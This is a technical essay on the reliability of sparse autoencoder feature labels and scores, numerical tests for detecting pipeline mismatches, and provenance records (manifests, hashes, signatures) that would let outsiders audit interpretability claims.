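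Neuron 0 in the first layer of GPT-2 Small has two labels on Neuronpedia. GPT-4 Turbo wrote "words that indicate personal names or locations". GPT-5 wrote that the neuron responds to mentions of a particular NBA player, including statistics and descriptions of play, and to repeated numerals. The labels overlap slightly, since a player's name is a personal name. Neither label has a score, and the page doesn't show which passages each explainer model was given, so the difference may come from the passages as well as the explainer models.

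Neuronpedia sometimes stores the explainer's answer as a label even when the explainer found no pattern. The entry for neuron 2771 begins "There is no specific pattern or word that causes activation in Neuron 4". The wrong number probably comes from the prompt, which may have shown three example neurons before this one. The label for neuron 2991 is a response from GPT-4 Turbo that it lacked information because all the activation values were zero. GPT-2's neurons almost never output exactly zero, so the zeros more likely come from rounding, dropping negative values or missing data. A program that counts every non-empty label as an explanation would count both of these.

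Newer explainers usually write better labels. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, asked a language model to write texts that fit each label and measured how often those texts activated the feature. They compared Neuronpedia's default labels, by GPT-4o mini, with labels by two newer models. The table gives the percentages for two layers of each subject model:

| Subject model | GPT-4o mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
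|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.0, 27.8 | 40.0, 49.4 | 38.9, 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.9, 27.9 | 55.7, 49.7 | 54.5, 46.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37.6, 16.2 | 44.4, 18.8 | 35.3, 18.6 |

Even the best labels often failed this test. One feature of Gemma 2 9B had the default label "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written from this label didn't activate the feature, but a text about the Dart programming language activated it strongly. GPT-5's label for a Llama feature, third-person verbs ending in "-s", was similarly wrong. The feature responded to film titles containing the word "Hates".

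### What a label's score measures

Most scores come from one of three tests. In each, a scorer (another language model) reads the label and makes predictions about the feature:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts the feature's strength on every token. The score is the correlation with the real strengths.
- Detection: the scorer decides whether the feature is active anywhere in a passage.
- Fuzzing: the scorer sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label.

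Scores are rare on Neuronpedia. Chen found stored fuzzing scores for only 12 of the first 1,200 features in a Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B.

The scores that do exist depend heavily on the setup. Van der Ben and colleagues changed the text collection, the random choice of passages, the explainer or the wording of the label, and kept the scorer the same. They then calculated the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

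ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time. Near 0, a feature's score says almost nothing about what it would get in another run. These are the results for Pythia-160M:

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Random choice of passages | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
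| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

A low ICC across text collections isn't always a fault, since a feature for legal language may be easier to explain from legal text. But scores shouldn't depend on which passages are randomly chosen, and they varied greatly with that choice. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw had no reliable overlap with the best ten in another. Fuzzing scores also changed when a label was reworded without changing its meaning, although a test of meaning should score both wordings about the same.

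On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections, even though the scores of individual features rose and fell. A dictionary's average score is therefore more stable than the score for any one label. Comparisons between dictionaries still need care, because the choice of passages accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores and the type of dictionary for less than 7%. The study used only one scorer and one layer per model, so scores may be more stable in other setups.

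A high score can also reflect how the test was built. In Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests, the code marks a token in an active passage only if its activation strength is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In inactive passages, it marks random tokens, basing the number on the average count of all active tokens, including weak ones. As a result, inactive passages average 3.6 marks and active ones average 1.9.

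Chen wrote a rule that only counts the marks and does not use the label. Over 1,001 stored runs for 500 GPT-2 features, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive passages) of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that produced the stored scores. The rule required the number of marks in the inactive passages as an input, but a version that estimated this number from the marks alone still reached 0.905.

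This doesn't mean that the language models were counting marks, since Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001 when Chen gave both kinds of passages the same pattern of marks. Chen also didn't find that any published ranking of dictionaries was wrong. But a score of 0.84 is less impressive when a rule can get 0.97 without the label. A useful control is to score each feature with another feature's label. In one simulation test on newly cut passages, the mean correlation was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which is good evidence that the real labels carried information.

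Old scores are hard to reproduce. In 112 of the 1,001 runs, the score Neuronpedia displays differed from the one Chen recalculated from the stored answers. Neuronpedia had installed the scoring code without fixing a revision, so the version it used is unknown. Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, the scorer for about half the runs, in June 2026, so nobody can repeat those runs with it.

### How often a feature misses texts like its own examples

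A label can correctly describe every passage on a feature's dashboard and still mislead, because the dashboard leaves out passages that fit the label but don't activate the feature. If a feature's top passages are all harmful requests, for example, the dashboard would look the same whether the feature responds to nearly all harmful requests or to half of them.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 short passages that activated each feature and asked GPT-4.1 mini to write ten similar ones. They measured the feature's sensitivity as the share of these new texts that activated it. They left labels out of the prompt because the new texts were less likely to activate the feature when labels were included, apparently because many labels were too general.

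One test used a Gemma Scope dictionary with a million features for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of those had 0.2 or less. So features with good interpretability scores usually had good sensitivity, but not always.

Tian and colleagues ran a blind test to check whether the new texts were poor imitations. People compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with real examples for that feature. They rated 79% of these texts "indistinguishable", and gave real activating passages the same rating 83% of the time. The features were therefore failing to activate on texts that people would expect to activate them.

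One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption. If a dictionary has features for both mathematics and algebra, training for sparsity can keep the mathematics feature from activating whenever the algebra feature does. Larger dictionaries have more such specialized features, which may help explain why average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million.

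These averages are probably too high for a randomly chosen feature, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare features and those that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. These exclusions removed 51% of the features in the smaller dictionaries and 79% in the largest.

### Three kinds of wrong label

Some labels are wrong from the start. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) read the top passages of 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary for the 27B model and found no coherent pattern for 155 of them. Of the 45 features with a pattern, 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label on Neuronpedia and 22 had an inaccurate one. The sample covered only one layer and one very wide dictionary, with 262,000 features. Better labels were more common at low indices, so the first few pages a visitor opens may make the labels seem more accurate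 than they are overall.

No explainer could have written a good label for most of those 155 features. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to separate such cases from the explainer's mistakes. An explainer can miss a pattern in spelling or context, which a better prompt might fix, but a dictionary can also contain features with no pattern or split one concept arbitrarily between two features. For example, features 13143 and 13256 in a Gemma 2 9B dictionary both respond to tokens that begin with "sta". The tool compares labels from three explainers and treats agreement as a sign of reliability, although explainers that read similar passages can make the same mistake.

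Better provenance makes a label that was wrong from the start easier to find and repair, because someone with the original passages and prompt can try another explainer. It would also show whether the activations were slightly off, as in OpenAI's GPT-2 data, which used the wrong GELU.

A correct label can also end up on the wrong feature or checkpoint. Neuronpedia hosts at least three dictionaries by Joseph Bloom for layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, and each has a feature 255. In a table that lists only "GPT-2 Small, layer 8, feature 255", the software label could refer to any of them. Retraining a dictionary with another seed creates the same problem because the indices then refer to different features. Recording the model revision, the dictionary's commit hash and the index with every label can prevent this error completely. Nobody seems to have counted how often it happens.

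Readers may not notice a misplaced label, because many labels are vague enough to fit several features. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) examined 722 features that experts had labeled by hand. Of these, 82.1% shared their exact label with at least one other feature, and 101 were labeled "plural nouns". On average, a label narrowed the choice from 722 features to about seven.

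McCann expected the problem to be worse for machine-written labels, but the human-labeled collection is unusual because so many of its features concern singular and plural forms. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found 111 different labels for 113 features on Neuronpedia. Machine-written labels are often longer, so exact repeats may be rarer, but differently worded labels can still be equally vague.

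The remaining fault is a label that was right until the model changed. Fine-tuning can give a feature a new role, as happened with refusal features in Gemma 2's chat model. Users can see from the provenance that a label came from the base model, but only new activations can show whether it still fits. The label is still right for the base model, so the chat model needs its own entry, because replacing the label everywhere would create a new error.

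### When a label is good enough

An imperfect label can still be a good search aid. A dictionary may have hundreds of thousands of features, and nobody can read that many dashboards. If a search returns 30 features and 20 are irrelevant, the user loses perhaps half an hour checking those 20.

Some evidence suggests that labels are informative enough for this. *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used activations to sort features into those for agency, events and the world of a story. Classifiers given only the Neuronpedia labels recovered these categories better than chance, even though the labels came from other datasets. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, sensibly uses such labels as brief aids for the reader and treats Neuronpedia's descriptions as a cross-check rather than ground truth.

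Search can also miss the most relevant features. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* selected 140 Gemma 3 features whose activity was related to criteria for judging summaries. Neuronpedia had no label for 27 of them, and most of the other labels were about topics such as numbers and code. The few apparent matches were mostly coincidences of wording, such as "statement of fact" for a criterion about facts. A search for "summary quality" would have missed these features, either because the labels don't describe what the features do or because the features track quality indirectly.

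A label needs more support when a conclusion depends on it. If someone uses a "harmful requests" feature as a monitor, its sensitivity matters more than its top-activating passages, because a feature with a sensitivity of 0.5 would miss about half of the requests that resemble its own examples. If someone counts labels to estimate how many features concern deception, wrong and missing labels directly affect the estimate. A search that finds no deception label is even weaker evidence that the model has no deception feature.

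Claims about how a feature affects the model's output need a different kind of test, because most explainers write labels from only the texts that activate the feature. GPT-2's feature 255 is labeled as being about software versions, but Neuronpedia lists " NX", " Vaugh" and " Gren" among the tokens it promotes most. The label may describe the feature's input well, but it is no reason to expect that strengthening the feature would make GPT-2 write about software.

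## Tests that detect a mismatch

A user can find most of these mismatches with a few small tests, run in pipeline order from tokens to finished scores. Each test needs reference values, which can come from the dictionary's publisher or from a second program that runs the same model.

| Test | What goes in | What should come out | If it fails, check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token IDs | A fixed text | The same list of integers | Tokenizer, special tokens, chat template, padding |
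| Activations | The reference token IDs | The same vectors at the hook point, within a tolerance | Model revision, weight processing, model code, hook point |
| Feature strengths | The reference activations for a fixed prompt | The same features with the same strengths, within a tolerance | Dictionary file, scaling, decoder bias, activation function |
| Reinsertion | The model's own activations, written back at the hook point | The model's normal loss | The code that replaces activations |
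| L0, FVU and spliced loss | A fixed dataset | The published figures | Context length, tokens counted, formulas, or an earlier step |

Feeding each of the first three tests with reference values keeps an error at one step from spoiling the next test.

### Tokens, activations and feature strengths

Token IDs are integers, so the two lists have to be identical. The user should run the tokenizer rather than rely on its configuration file, which can be misleading. TransformerLens' *Contributing*, a guide for the library's developers, gives the example of Cohere's models, whose configuration turns BOS off although the tokenizer adds it anyway. Tokenizing "hello" and looking at the first token ID shows whether BOS was added. The guide also warns against copying the setting from a related model, since a chat version may add BOS where the base version does not.

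To check activations, the user compares two programs stage by stage, starting with the embeddings, to find the first place where they differ. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* recommends 32-bit precision, the plain "eager" version of attention and unprocessed weights. The kind of difference often narrows down the cause. Wrong embeddings in Gemma suggest a missing scaling factor. If the queries, keys and values match but the attention output doesn't, the code has probably split them into heads incorrectly.

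The same page advises starting with a single token, where most bugs show up, and then moving to longer prompts. The longer prompts are essential because with only one token, attention puts all its weight on that token, so a wrong rotary base has no effect. The page's quick comparison code feeds the model one BOS token and checks that the logits agree within 0.0001, so a model with the wrong rotary base would pass.

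Cosine similarity is a poor measure for this test. It equals 1 for two vectors that differ only by a positive scaling factor, so the size of the difference between the vectors is a safer measure.

If the activations match but the feature strengths don't, the pattern of errors helps again:

- All strengths are wrong by the same ratio. The publisher probably folded the scaling factor into the weights in a different way.
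- Each feature is off by its own constant. The loader has probably skipped the decoder bias or subtracted it twice.
- There are many extra weak features. The loader may have ignored the JumpReLU thresholds.
- The active features are completely different. The file is probably another dictionary.

Neuronpedia lists the architecture of a layer 12 Gemma Scope dictionary as JumpReLU and its activation function as ReLU. Both entries can be right, since code can build JumpReLU from a ReLU and a threshold. But a loader that applied only the ReLU would output extra weak features, and this test would detect the error.

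### Reinsertion and summary scores

Spliced loss depends on code that replaces activations while the model runs, and that code can have bugs. In the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Marks proposed running the same code with the model's true activations in place of the reconstructions. The loss should stay at GPT-2's normal value of about 3.3. If it doesn't, the code may be writing to the wrong place, mixing up token positions or averaging over different tokens.

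Passing this check proves fairly little, because the loss also stays the same if the code reads and writes at the wrong hook point or never replaces anything. A second run should therefore replace the activations with zeros and confirm that the loss rises sharply. For layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists a loss of 2.94 for the normal model, 3.05 with the dictionary and 12.44 with the activations removed. Both programs in the GPT-2 dispute would probably have passed, so the check would not have explained the dispute, but it would have ruled out one possible cause.

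Reinsertion is one of the few numerical tests that can reasonably require exact equality, since the code only copies numbers back. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* describes a similar check on a reimplementation of J-Lens. When its matrix J is set to the identity matrix, J-Lens should give the same output as the logit lens, an older method that reads predictions directly from intermediate activations. The largest difference between the two outputs was exactly 0.

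The last test compares L0, FVU and spliced loss with published figures. For the same Gemma dictionary, Neuronpedia lists an L0 of 80.47 and an explained variance of 0.75, which corresponds to an FVU of 0.25 if the formula subtracts the mean. The page gives a context size of 1,024 for the dictionary and 128 for some of its evaluations, but doesn't make clear which applies to these scores. Changing the context length changed the FVU of one Pythia dictionary fivefold, so a user with a correct setup could still get figures that differ from the published ones.

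### Why exact equality is the wrong standard

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so two correct programs can get different sums from the same numbers if they add them in a different order. Between 64 and 128, the 16-bit format bf16 can only represent multiples of 0.5. If a program starts with 100 and adds 0.2 twice, the result rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 100.4, which rounds to 100.5.

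The order of additions can change with the batch size, the number of texts the model processes together. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gave exactly the same result every time. But the first row of the result changed when the GPU computed it alone instead of with 2,047 others. For small batches, GPU code often splits each long sum among several processor cores, which changes the order. This affects matrix multiplication, attention and RMSNorm.

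The differences can show up in the generated text. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen3 model the same question 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". After the team replaced the GPU code with versions that always add numbers in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

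LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a program for running language models. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab with an 8B model, the approach increased the run time from 26 to 42 seconds. It also doesn't guarantee the same numbers on a different GPU or with another version of PyTorch, so an outsider still can't expect an exact match.

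According to TransformerLens, a tiny difference can become a large one in mixture-of-experts models such as Mixtral when it changes which expert is used. If a router scores two experts at 1.000 and 0.999, an error of 0.002 can reverse their order. Recording which experts each program used helps diagnose a mismatch. If the activations differ only at tokens where the programs used different experts, rounding is a plausible cause.

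Dictionaries can amplify errors in the same way. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.501 stays 0.501, but 0.499 becomes 0. A test that compares feature strengths should therefore allow features to appear or disappear if they are close to the threshold, or to the cutoff of a TopK dictionary.

### Setting a tolerance

TransformerLens gives typical values for the largest difference between its new loader and Hugging Face's code:

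| Precision and attention code | Largest difference from rounding |
|---|---|
| 32-bit, eager | Under 0.00005 |
| 32-bit, PyTorch's faster attention | Under 0.0005 |
| bf16, eager | Under 0.01 |

These limits don't transfer to every hook point. Some entries of the residual stream are in the thousands, and near 3,000 the steps of bf16 are 16 apart, so a limit of 0.01 would reject a correct setup. A tolerance relative to the size of the activations works better, and the user can measure it:

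1. Take a setup that is known to be correct, and run a fixed set of prompts through it many times.
2. Change only things that shouldn't matter, such as the batch size, the amount of padding and the attention code.
3. At each hook point, record the largest difference between runs, divided by the typical size of the activation.
4. Set the tolerance somewhat above that, perhaps at twice the largest value.
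5. Break the setup on purpose, for example by removing BOS or reading the next layer, and confirm that the test fails.

Step 2 matters because identical runs on one machine may match bit for bit, which would suggest a tolerance of zero. Step 5 shows whether the test can detect a mistake. If the correct runs differ by up to 0.3% and the tolerance is 0.6%, a mistake that changes the activations by 0.4% will pass the test.

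Padding and batch size are worth varying separately. Bergson's *Numerical Stability* describes a diagnostic for a tool that computes per-example gradients. The diagnostic tests padded batches and equal-length batches, then tries stricter settings until it finds which ones the model needs.

Another test compares a program's error with the error that lower precision causes alone. The documentation for AWS Neuron, Amazon's software for its own AI chips, describes running the original model in 32-bit and in bf16, running the converted version, and then dividing the converted version's error by the original's bf16 error. A ratio near 1 means the conversion added no further error, while a ratio of 3 to 10 means a likely bug. If the ratio is far above 10, the code has probably left out a step or used a wrong formula.

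When a difference falls near the limit, TransformerLens recommends running both programs in 64-bit precision. This shrinks rounding errors by about eight orders of magnitude but doesn't shrink a difference caused by a bug. The test is easy to run on GPT-2, but for a 27B model the weights alone would take 216 GB. It isn't possible when the reference is a file of stored activations.

Thinking Machines Lab argues against the habit of raising the tolerance until a test passes. TransformerLens' rules for AI coding agents (*AGENTS.md*) forbid attributing a difference to noise without evidence.

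### Test suites in use

TransformerLens has the most extensive tests of the model side. It describes four variants of a test model: the new loader with default settings, the new loader in compatibility mode, the new loader with old hook names but original weights, and the old loader as a reference. If the variant with old names and original weights matches Hugging Face's predictions but the compatibility mode doesn't, the fault is in the weight processing. The developer can then turn on folding and each kind of centring one at a time until the difference appears. The named test models are all versions of GPT-2, so they don't cover the special cases in Gemma or OLMo 2.

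A separate tool compares each component of a model with its Hugging Face equivalent. By default, it allows an absolute and a relative difference of 0.0001, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.benchmarks.component_outputs module*. It reports the largest difference and percentiles as well as the mean, so a few large differences are visible even when the mean is small.

The library's full verification of a model has four main phases. TransformerLens' *Model Registry* gives the pass marks:

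| Phase | What it checks | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predictions match Hugging Face's | 100% |
| 2 | Hooks and gradients work | 75%, and logits and loss must match |
| 3 | Weight processing preserves predictions | 75%, and logits and loss must match |
| 4 | Generated text is coherent | None; below 50% adds a note |

A model can therefore be marked as verified even if some of its hook tests fail, which matters more to interpretability users than to people who only need predictions. TransformerLens also warns that a wrong BOS setting or a missing scaling step may only lower the phase 4 score. Users should check the individual scores, especially for small models.

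Test coverage of the old loader is worse. After version 3.0 came out, TransformerLens still listed its end-to-end tests as "quarantined" (switched off) because tests interfered with one another. The guide describes changes to the old loader as "essentially untested" at that level. Many older notebooks use this loader, as do many users of the GPT-2 dictionaries.

Dumas lists 26 model classes that worked with nnterp in late 2025, four of which had incomplete support for attention probabilities. The list doesn't include the class that Pythia uses. nnterp also warns users if nobody has run its tests with their installed versions of the underlying libraries, according to nnterp's *Model Validation & Testing*. This warning is useful because any minor release of Hugging Face's library can break code that relies on the library's layout, according to TransformerLens.

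nnterp's load-time tests have no reference values for the activations, so they can't detect a wrong revision of the right model or a missing BOS token. Some of them don't run if the user postpones loading the weights, and the attention test runs only when the user asks for attention probabilities. nnterp suggests that a model that loads successfully is "probably working correctly", which seems fair for the model's code but says nothing about a dictionary attached to it. Neither library's model checks include the feature-strength test, so users have to add it themselves.

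### Which test catches which failure

This table assumes that the first three tests use reference inputs, as described above, and that the last one starts from text.

| Failure | Token IDs | Activations | Feature strengths | Reinsertion | L0, FVU, spliced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tokenizer or missing BOS | Yes | No | No | No | Usually |
| Wrong revision or fine-tuned model | No | Yes | No | No | Sometimes |
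| Centred weights instead of raw | No | Yes | No | No | Probably |
| Wrong rotary base | No | With long prompts | No | No | Sometimes |
| Wrong hook point | No | Yes | No | No | Usually |
| Missing scaling or decoder bias | No | No | Yes | No | Usually |
| Dictionary trained with another seed | No | No | Yes | No | Rarely |
| Faulty replacement code | No | No | No | Usually | Spliced loss only |
| Texts longer than in training | No | No | No | No | With long test texts |
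| Different metric formula | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Label on the wrong feature | No | No | With the label's own examples | No | No |

The summary scores respond to the widest range of failures, but they give little help in locating one. They can also miss errors completely.

### Errors that averages hide

If a conversion program swaps two of a dictionary's features, both get the wrong label, but L0, FVU and spliced loss stay the same because the order of the features doesn't affect the reconstructions. If a loader silences one feature that should be active on 0.1% of tokens, L0 falls by 0.001, which is far too little to notice, but any claim about that feature is wrong.

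Errors at a few positions are almost as easy to miss. If a bug affects one token in 1,000 and raises the loss there by 5, the average loss rises by only 0.005, while the Gemma dictionary adds 0.11 even when it works correctly. A correct dictionary can also raise the loss unevenly. A commenter on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* tested one layer of GPT-2 Small and found that most texts had a similar loss, with a long tail of much worse ones. Plotting the loss by position, as Riggs did in the GPT-2 dispute, can reveal a failure that is not visible in the average.

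Some scores also compress the differences. Neuronpedia gives the Gemma dictionary a loss score of 0.99, where 1 means no damage and 0 means as much damage as removing the activations:

(12.44 − 3.05) / (12.44 − 2.94) = 0.99

If a mismatch doubled the damage from 0.11 to 0.22, the score would fall only to 0.98. Comparing the losses directly is more sensitive. KL divergence can reveal changes that spliced loss misses, because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Spliced loss uses only the probability of the correct token, and improvements on some tokens can cancel harm on others.

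Comparing feature strengths one by one avoids the averaging, but only tests features that the prompt activates. Feature 92 of Bloom's layer 6 dictionary is active on 0.035% of tokens. If its activations were spread evenly, a random 128-token prompt would have about a 4% chance of activating it. Anyone planning to make a claim about a particular feature should therefore add a few passages from its dashboard to the test, and some similar passages that shouldn't activate it.

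## Records that would let an outsider audit the evidence

Most tests for a mismatch need reference values, and often only the people who made an artifact can supply them. Take a made-up claim: "Feature 4127 of this dictionary fires on deceptive text." To rerun the experiment behind it, an auditor needs every file and setting that turns a text into a feature strength. The auditor also needs to know what the claim means:

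- Which texts count as deceptive, and who decided?
- Which honest texts did the researchers use for comparison?
- Does "fires" mean any strength above zero, or does it have a higher cutoff?
- Is one active token in a text enough?

The cutoff for counting a feature as active can change how well it seems to detect deception. Suppose the feature is active somewhere in 90 of 100 deceptive texts and 60 of 100 honest ones, which makes it look like a poor detector. If only activation strengths above 2 count, the totals might fall to 70 and 5, and the feature would look like a fairly good detector.

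Text length matters too. A feature active on a random 1% of tokens will appear at least once in about 39% of 50-token texts and 87% of 200-token texts. If the deceptive texts were long stories and the honest ones short answers, a meaningless feature could look like a sign of deception.

Some published dictionaries include very little of this information. *SAE*, the Hugging Face card for a GPT-2 Small dictionary, lists the model's name, the layer, the width, the training dataset and the number of training tokens. It doesn't give the model revision, BOS setting, context length or scaling. It also doesn't give the hook point, so "Layer 6" is ambiguous.

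The card also lists an L0 of 3,058.6 for a dictionary with 6,144 features, so about half the features are active on a typical token. That is very high for a sparse autoencoder. An outsider can't tell from the card whether the dictionary is that dense or the measurement left out a step such as scaling.

### A sample manifest

A manifest would put the missing information in one machine-readable file. The table lists twenty fields for the deception claim, assuming the dictionary comes from Gemma Scope 2. It also shows which fields SAELens configurations, Gemma Scope 2's files and paper, and Neuronpedia's pages already cover. A dash means there is no known entry.

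| Field | Example | SAELens | Gemma Scope 2 | Neuronpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model and commit hash | `google/gemma-3-4b-it` and its hash | Name | Name | Name |
| Model code and number format | Library versions, bf16 | Partly | — | Partly |
| Tokenizer and commit hash | Same repository and hash as the model | — | — | — |
| Special tokens | Chat template, one BOS token | BOS setting | Partly, in the paper | — |
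| Context length and padding | 1,024 tokens, no padding | Length | Length, in the paper | Length |
| Weight processing | None | Yes | — | — |
| Hook point | Residual stream after block 17 | Yes | Yes | Older releases |
| Input scaling | None, factor already in the weights | Yes | In the paper | — |
| Decoder bias | Not subtracted before encoding | Yes | In the paper | — |
| Activation function | JumpReLU, thresholds in the file | Yes | In the paper | Older releases |
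| Dictionary file and hash | Folder path and SHA-256 hash | Name | Path | Path |
| Training text | Dataset, revision, number of tokens | Dataset name | Partly, in the paper | Dataset name |
| L0, FVU and spliced loss | Values, formulas and test text | — | L0 in a file, others in the paper | Values |
| Feature index | 4127 | — | — | Yes |
| Dashboard text | Dataset, revision, number and length of passages | — | — | Name and size |
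| Label and its origin | Label, explainer, prompt, passages shown | — | — | Label and explainer |
| Label score | Test, scorer, score with shuffled labels | — | — | A few features |
| Test texts | 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts of similar length | — | — | — |
| Cutoff and result | Above 2 on any token: 70 and 5 texts | — | — | — |
| Expected outputs | Token IDs, activations and strengths for a fixed prompt | — | — | Strengths on stored passages |

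SAELens records most of the numerical settings because its training program needs them. Gemma Scope 2 has a `config.json` file for each dictionary, and McDougall and colleagues recommend using it to look up the exact L0. Several other settings are only in the paper, where a program can't easily read them. Their sample code loads a dictionary by release name and ID, without specifying a revision. Neuronpedia has the most information about labels.

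If a publisher adds only one field, it should probably be the expected outputs. A fixed prompt with its token IDs, part of its activation and its ten strongest features takes a few kilobytes, and can reveal a mistake in almost any of the numerical settings, including one nobody thought to list. For this claim, the publisher should add a deceptive passage that activates feature 4127 and an honest one that doesn't. But a bug in the code that produced the expected outputs can make them wrong too, as the GELU error in OpenAI's GPT-2 data shows.

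### Checksums and pinned revisions

A checksum, or hash, is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, the usual kind, produces 64 hexadecimal characters for a file of any size, and changing a single byte gives a completely different string. If the hash of the auditor's copy of the dictionary matches the one in the manifest, the auditor has, for all practical purposes, the same file. A commit hash identifies the contents of a whole repository in the same way.

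The manifest also has to specify what the program hashed. Two configuration files can contain the same settings in a different order:

`{"layer": 17, "width": 16384}`

`{"width": 16384, "layer": 17}`

Two files can contain the same settings but have different file hashes because the order or spacing differs. Some projects avoid this by converting the settings to a canonical form, with a fixed order and fixed spacing, before hashing them. *LY-GWM-RoboCasa-Human300* (2026), a robotics paper, publishes both kinds of hash and warns that they are not interchangeable. An auditor who computes the wrong kind will get a mismatch even if the file is correct.

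Hashes don't work well for checking recomputed activations, because even a tiny rounding difference changes the hash. The auditor should compare the activation values within a tolerance instead.

A hash stored in the same repository as the file gives little protection against deliberate changes, because anyone who can replace the file can also replace the hash. *Correct Now, Insufficient Later* (2026), a paper on compressing the text given to language models, describes its manifest as "an integrity check, not a trusted timestamp or third-party attestation".

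### Signatures and build records

A digital signature shows who approved a set of files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains the Open Source Security Foundation's signature format for AI models. The publisher's software hashes every file in a bundle, such as the weights, configuration, tokenizer and datasets, then signs the list of hashes with a private key. A user's software verifies the signature with the matching public key and hashes the files again to check them against the list.

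If someone takes over a publisher's account and swaps the dictionary, the signature check fails unless they also have the private key. But a dictionary can have a valid signature and still contain the publisher's own mistakes, such as a wrong scaling setting.

The format has an optional section for custom fields, although support for it was still to come in June 2025. The page for the signing software, *model-signing 1.1.1*, also lists a plan to sign the contents of model cards. Interpretability researchers can already put the manifest in the same folder as the dictionary and sign both. The subject model is usually in someone else's repository, so the manifest would identify it by its hash.

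Signatures leave open how the files came about. In Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, the same group notes that nothing on a model hub shows whether an upload matches what its trainers intended. Build attestations address part of this problem. They are statements that a particular process, with particular inputs, produced a file. in-toto is a common format for such statements, and SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines how far users can trust them:

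| Build level | Requirement | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 1 | A statement of how the build went | Helps prevent mistakes |
| 2 | A hosted build service signs the statement | Weak protection against tampering |
| 3 | The build service is hardened against attack | Strong protection against tampering |

For a dictionary, the "build" is the training run. A level 1 statement could give the commit hash of the training script, the revisions of the model and dataset, and the hash of the finished file. Many researchers train on their own machines or a university cluster, so level 1 is probably as far as most would get. It would still be useful, because it would lead a reader to the code that ran. It wouldn't show that the code matches its description, and the ghost gradient bug is an example of a mismatch.

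### Bills of materials, dataset metadata and model cards

An AI bill of materials lists the components of an AI system and describes how they relate. SPDX and CycloneDX are the two main formats, and neither seems to have fields designed for dictionaries or feature labels.

SPDX has optional properties for a model's training, data preprocessing, hyperparameters and explainability. According to SPDX's *modelExplainability*, the explainability property holds free text about methods such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Someone could paste a feature label into it, but software could not interpret the text.

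The hyperparameter property is more useful because it stores pairs of names and values, such as "epoch" and "100" in an SPDX example. A publisher could add "hook_point" or "prepend_bos" the same way. But unless publishers agree on the names, a program can't compare one dictionary's settings with another's.

CycloneDX developers drafted an explainability section, then removed it because they considered explainability "an emerging field of study". They suggested using general annotations for high-level information and left the details for a future version.

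Croissant, a metadata format for machine-learning datasets, suits activation caches better. It describes a dataset's files, their checksums and the fields in each record. A publisher could use it to declare which column holds the token IDs and which holds the activations, but would still have to add the hook point and weight processing to the metadata.

Model cards are mostly prose, so they can hold anything and are easy to write but hard to check automatically. Even careful publishers make mistakes in them. The Gemma Scope 2 card, for example, has the wrong model name. A program could generate the card from the manifest so that the two always match.

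### Proposals for interpretability records

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Chouman, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each part of a network. The record has six fields: the part's name, the concepts associated with it, its relations to other parts, statistics, instructions for changing its behavior, and measurements specific to attention heads. The concept field can hold labels from a sparse autoencoder.

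The format is designed for searching. In a test on an image classifier, 96.8% of the top five results were relevant, compared with 20.4% for a mostly keyword-based search of the same statistics. The format's six fields don't include a model revision, a dictionary hash or the origin of a label, so an auditor couldn't rely on the format without extra fields.

Search and auditing may require different records. An auditor needs the names and statistics in the full record, but including them made search results worse for GPT-2's attention heads, where searching only concepts and relations worked best.

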